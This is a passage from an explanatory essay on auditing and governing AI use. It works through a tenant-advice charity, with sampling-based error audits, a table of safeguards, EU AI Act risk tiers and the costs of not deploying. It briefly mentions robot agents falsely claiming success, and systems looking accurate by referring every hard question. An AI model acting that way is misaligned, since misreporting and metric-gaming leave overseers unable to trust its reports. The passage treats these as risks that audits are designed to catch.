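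The system itself can identify some of the questions that need a person. For instance, it could refer a question when its search finds no supporting document. The provider should then report how many questions the system refers as well as how many it answers correctly, because a system can look accurate by referring every difficult question.

People who avoid using AI for a task because it once did that task badly may never discover that a newer model does it well. The charity could guard against this by testing each new model on old cases, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Nobody has measured the gaps in a real system, so the doubling in Gans's random case is not an estimate for any product. The advice to examine one's own tasks doesn't depend on that figure.

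### Auditing one's own tasks

Many tasks have no benchmark to reweight. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* uses a more generous count than Mercor's map, but still finds that the agent benchmarks it examined together cover only 56.5% of work activities. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do a whole job.

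An organisation can instead audit its own use. Suppose the charity takes a random sample of 300 AI-written letters, has an experienced adviser check each one against the case file, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, then

chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a clean sample of 300 would occur only about 5% of the time. The charity can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives a simple rule, that the sample has to be about three divided by the error rate one wants to rule out:

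| Error rate to rule out | Clean sample needed | If reviewers catch half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Finding one error in the 300 letters would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and finding three would raise it to about 2.6%. Even if the sample has no errors, the true rate could be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 errors in 10,000 letters.

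At ten minutes each, checking 300 letters takes 50 hours and checking 3,000 takes 500. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A small charity can therefore show by sampling that errors in its letters are uncommon, but not that the AI almost never gets an eviction deadline wrong. For deadlines, it needs a check that doesn't rely on the AI being nearly perfect.

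Doubling the sample works only if reviewers catch half of this system's errors. The charity could estimate the share they catch by planting known errors, but if the AI makes a kind of mistake that reviewers can't recognise, checking more letters won't reveal it.

The overall figure can also hide frequent errors in a category where mistakes do serious harm. If 5% of the letters concern evictions, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate for eviction letters could still be as high as about 18%, so the charity should sample them separately. It should also repeat the audit when the model, the instructions or the mix of cases changes.

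An audit fails in a different way when an opponent picks the cases, as in the refund example. A kind of claim that makes up 0.1% of past cases will probably be missing from a sample of 300, but a fraudster can submit it repeatedly. A larger sample of ordinary cases doesn't solve this. The organisation should pay people to look for weaknesses, limit how often anyone can submit a case, watch for sudden runs of similar cases and cap what it can lose on each case.

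### Matching safeguards to problems

An audit measures errors, but other measures have to catch them or limit the damage. The main ones address different problems:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Errors that someone can describe in advance | Writing and updating the tests |
| Independent second opinions | Errors that no test covers | A second person's time or another AI run |
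| Limits on irreversible actions | Errors that are rare but severe | Delays and approvals |
| Delayed follow-up | Errors that only outcomes reveal | Months of contact and record-keeping |
| Keeping human skill in practice | Reviewers who can no longer spot errors | Some of the time AI would save |

Automatic tests are usually the place to start, because they cost almost nothing to rerun. In Cuadron and Gupta's programming experiment, agents finished more of their work when they were told that a test had failed and were allowed one repair attempt. But tests miss whatever they don't check, as with the code that works but isn't secure. The charity's software could check that every letter has the right name and case number, but not that it makes the tenant's best argument.

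A second opinion can cover that gap if it is independent. A fresh AI judge caught most of the robot agents' false claims of success, but models from different companies gave many of the same wrong answers in ORQA. The overlap varies by task. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the six models mostly succeeded on different items. Even there, disagreement would show only that something was wrong, because every model failed at least close to 90% of the tasks. A human reviewer gives a more independent opinion by doing the task before seeing the AI's answer, which also avoids automation bias. This takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it makes sense only for a sample or for the most serious cases.

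There is less experimental evidence for limits on irreversible actions, but they reduce the damage an error can do even if nobody knows how often the error happens. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving kept the cars off roads where a mistake at high speed could kill someone, while they continued driving in cities. Similarly, the charity could let the AI draft anything but send nothing to a court without an adviser's approval. If 10 of 200 letters a day go to courts, staff would have only those 10 to approve, whereas they would probably stop reading carefully if they had to approve all 200.

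Follow-up comes too late for the first people an error affects, but it can stop a fault from continuing for years. Charlotin's database of invented material in court cases, for example, showed that the number of new cases was falling. Follow-up works less well when outcomes have many causes, as in counselling, where researchers would have to follow hundreds of clients, including those who stopped using the service.

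The evidence that people lose skills comes mainly from the disputed colonoscopy study, but regular practice is a precaution that takes fairly little time. Suppose AI cuts the time for a letter from 40 minutes to 10. If advisers write one letter in ten without AI, the average rises to only 13 minutes. Practice also lets the charity keep comparing AI and human work, and means staff can take over if the system fails.

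For the charity's four tasks, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Worst likely missed error | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | An urgent message waits in the wrong queue | Use AI, with a keyword check for evictions and a monthly sample |
| Drafting letters | A false statement about the tenant's case | Use AI, with an adviser comparing each letter with the file |
| Calculating deadlines | The tenant misses a hearing and loses the home | Use ordinary software for the dates, with a person confirming the type of case |
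| Advising on a settlement | The tenant gives up a strong claim | An adviser decides, and AI only lists documents and questions |

The table puts letters and settlement advice under different rules, although both involve housing law and AI writes fluently about both. An adviser can check a letter against the file in ten minutes. But the tenant may never find out whether settling was a mistake, and the landlord has no reason to mention it, so settlement advice belongs with work that is hard to check and that AI may do badly.

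### Rules based on stakes or performance

Regulators can't examine every task in every office, but they can sort uses of AI by how much harm an error could do, or ask for evidence that a particular system works.

The EU's AI Act mostly starts with stakes. It bans some uses, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones and asks less of the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. An AI system can enter the high-risk category in two ways:

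- **Listed uses.** Annex III of the Act covers eight areas, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
- **Regulated products.** The Act also covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the category depends on whether the AI affects safety and whether the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

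Neither set of high-risk rules applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October, the bodies had published one of these standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mostly delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

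Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption is sensible for a program that renames files, but an error in a narrow task can still have serious consequences, as when an AI system copies the wrong hearing date from a letter.

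Regulators can sort AI uses by stakes before anyone has measured an error rate, which matters most where errors are hard to see. They also don't have to re-sort them whenever a company releases a better model. But uses that aren't on the list can still cause harm. The justice category is about AI for courts, so it probably wouldn't cover a charity's AI advice to tenants. Most AI-written business software would probably fall outside the list too, although a separate EU law sets security requirements for many digital products.

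Medical device law considers both the harm an error could cause and how well the device performs. In the EU, diagnostic software belongs to a higher risk class if a wrong result could lead to death or serious harm. The manufacturer then has to provide clinical evidence that the device works as intended, and monitor it after it goes on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI devices can fall under both device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. To reduce duplication, the 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify which duties by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

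This approach suits a device with a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in mammograms. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which can answer questions about tumours, tenancies and tax. Clinical studies are also slow, so the evidence may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Benchmarks are faster, and regulators are giving them a larger role, but *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 studies of their shortcomings. A rule that allows any system above a certain score would encourage developers to train for the test, and would not catch errors that the graders miss.

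The two approaches work best together. The stakes determine how much evidence a system needs, and its performance determines whether it passes. If the charity would only have to apologize for a wrong letter, an audit of 300 letters that finds no errors may be enough. If someone could lose their home because of an error, even 3,000 letters without one might not be enough, and the charity would need a safeguard as well.

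### The cost of not deploying

Holding back AI can also harm people, although those people are harder to identify. Suppose the charity receives 10,000 enquiries a year and its advisers have time for 2,000. Of the 8,000 tenants who get no answer, 30%, or 2,400 people, miss a step that matters, such as replying to a court. Suppose too that an AI adviser would make a serious mistake in 8% of cases, compared with 5% for the human advisers.

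If the charity offers AI to the 8,000 tenants who now get no help, and they follow its advice, 640 of them will suffer from a mistake, down from 2,400. If it replaces its advisers with AI, 60 more people a year will get bad advice. The same error rate therefore supports the first use and counts against the second, but a rule that AI must match a human expert would block both.

The result depends on a wrong answer doing no more harm than no answer. A tenant who gets no answer might ask a friend or go to the court and find out, while one who reads a confident wrong answer might stay at home. If each AI mistake did four times as much harm as a missed step, the 640 mistakes would do slightly more harm than having no service. Funders might also treat the AI service as a reason to pay for fewer advisers, which would gradually turn the helpful use into the harmful one.

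Delaying or restricting AI can also cause harm. In the hospital trial of software that analyses nurses' record-keeping, the death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in units with the system. If that difference carried over to a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, a year's delay would mean about 80 more deaths. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways presumably sends some passengers back to human drivers, who have more injury crashes on average by the company's figures, though these averages don't show which is safer near a construction zone. Gans also expects users to be too cautious when they can't tell where a system is reliable, because fear of a rare disaster stops them from using it for tasks it does well.

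In counselling, the case for deployment is harder to judge. The chatbots in the study that Bauer cites responded unsafely to crises more often than therapists did, but many people in a crisis have no therapist to call. An organisation running a helpline with a long waiting list needs to know whether those people would be better off with the chatbot or with nobody, and the study doesn't show this.

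A waiting list also lets the charity test whether AI advice helps. If it can offer the advice to only some of the waiting tenants at first, it can choose them at random, tell them they are using AI, give them a way to reach a person in an emergency, and follow up both groups. About 50 tenants in each group would probably be enough to detect a fall in missed steps from 30% to 8%. Detecting a rare but serious harm would take thousands, so the charity should keep the emergency route open even after a good first result.
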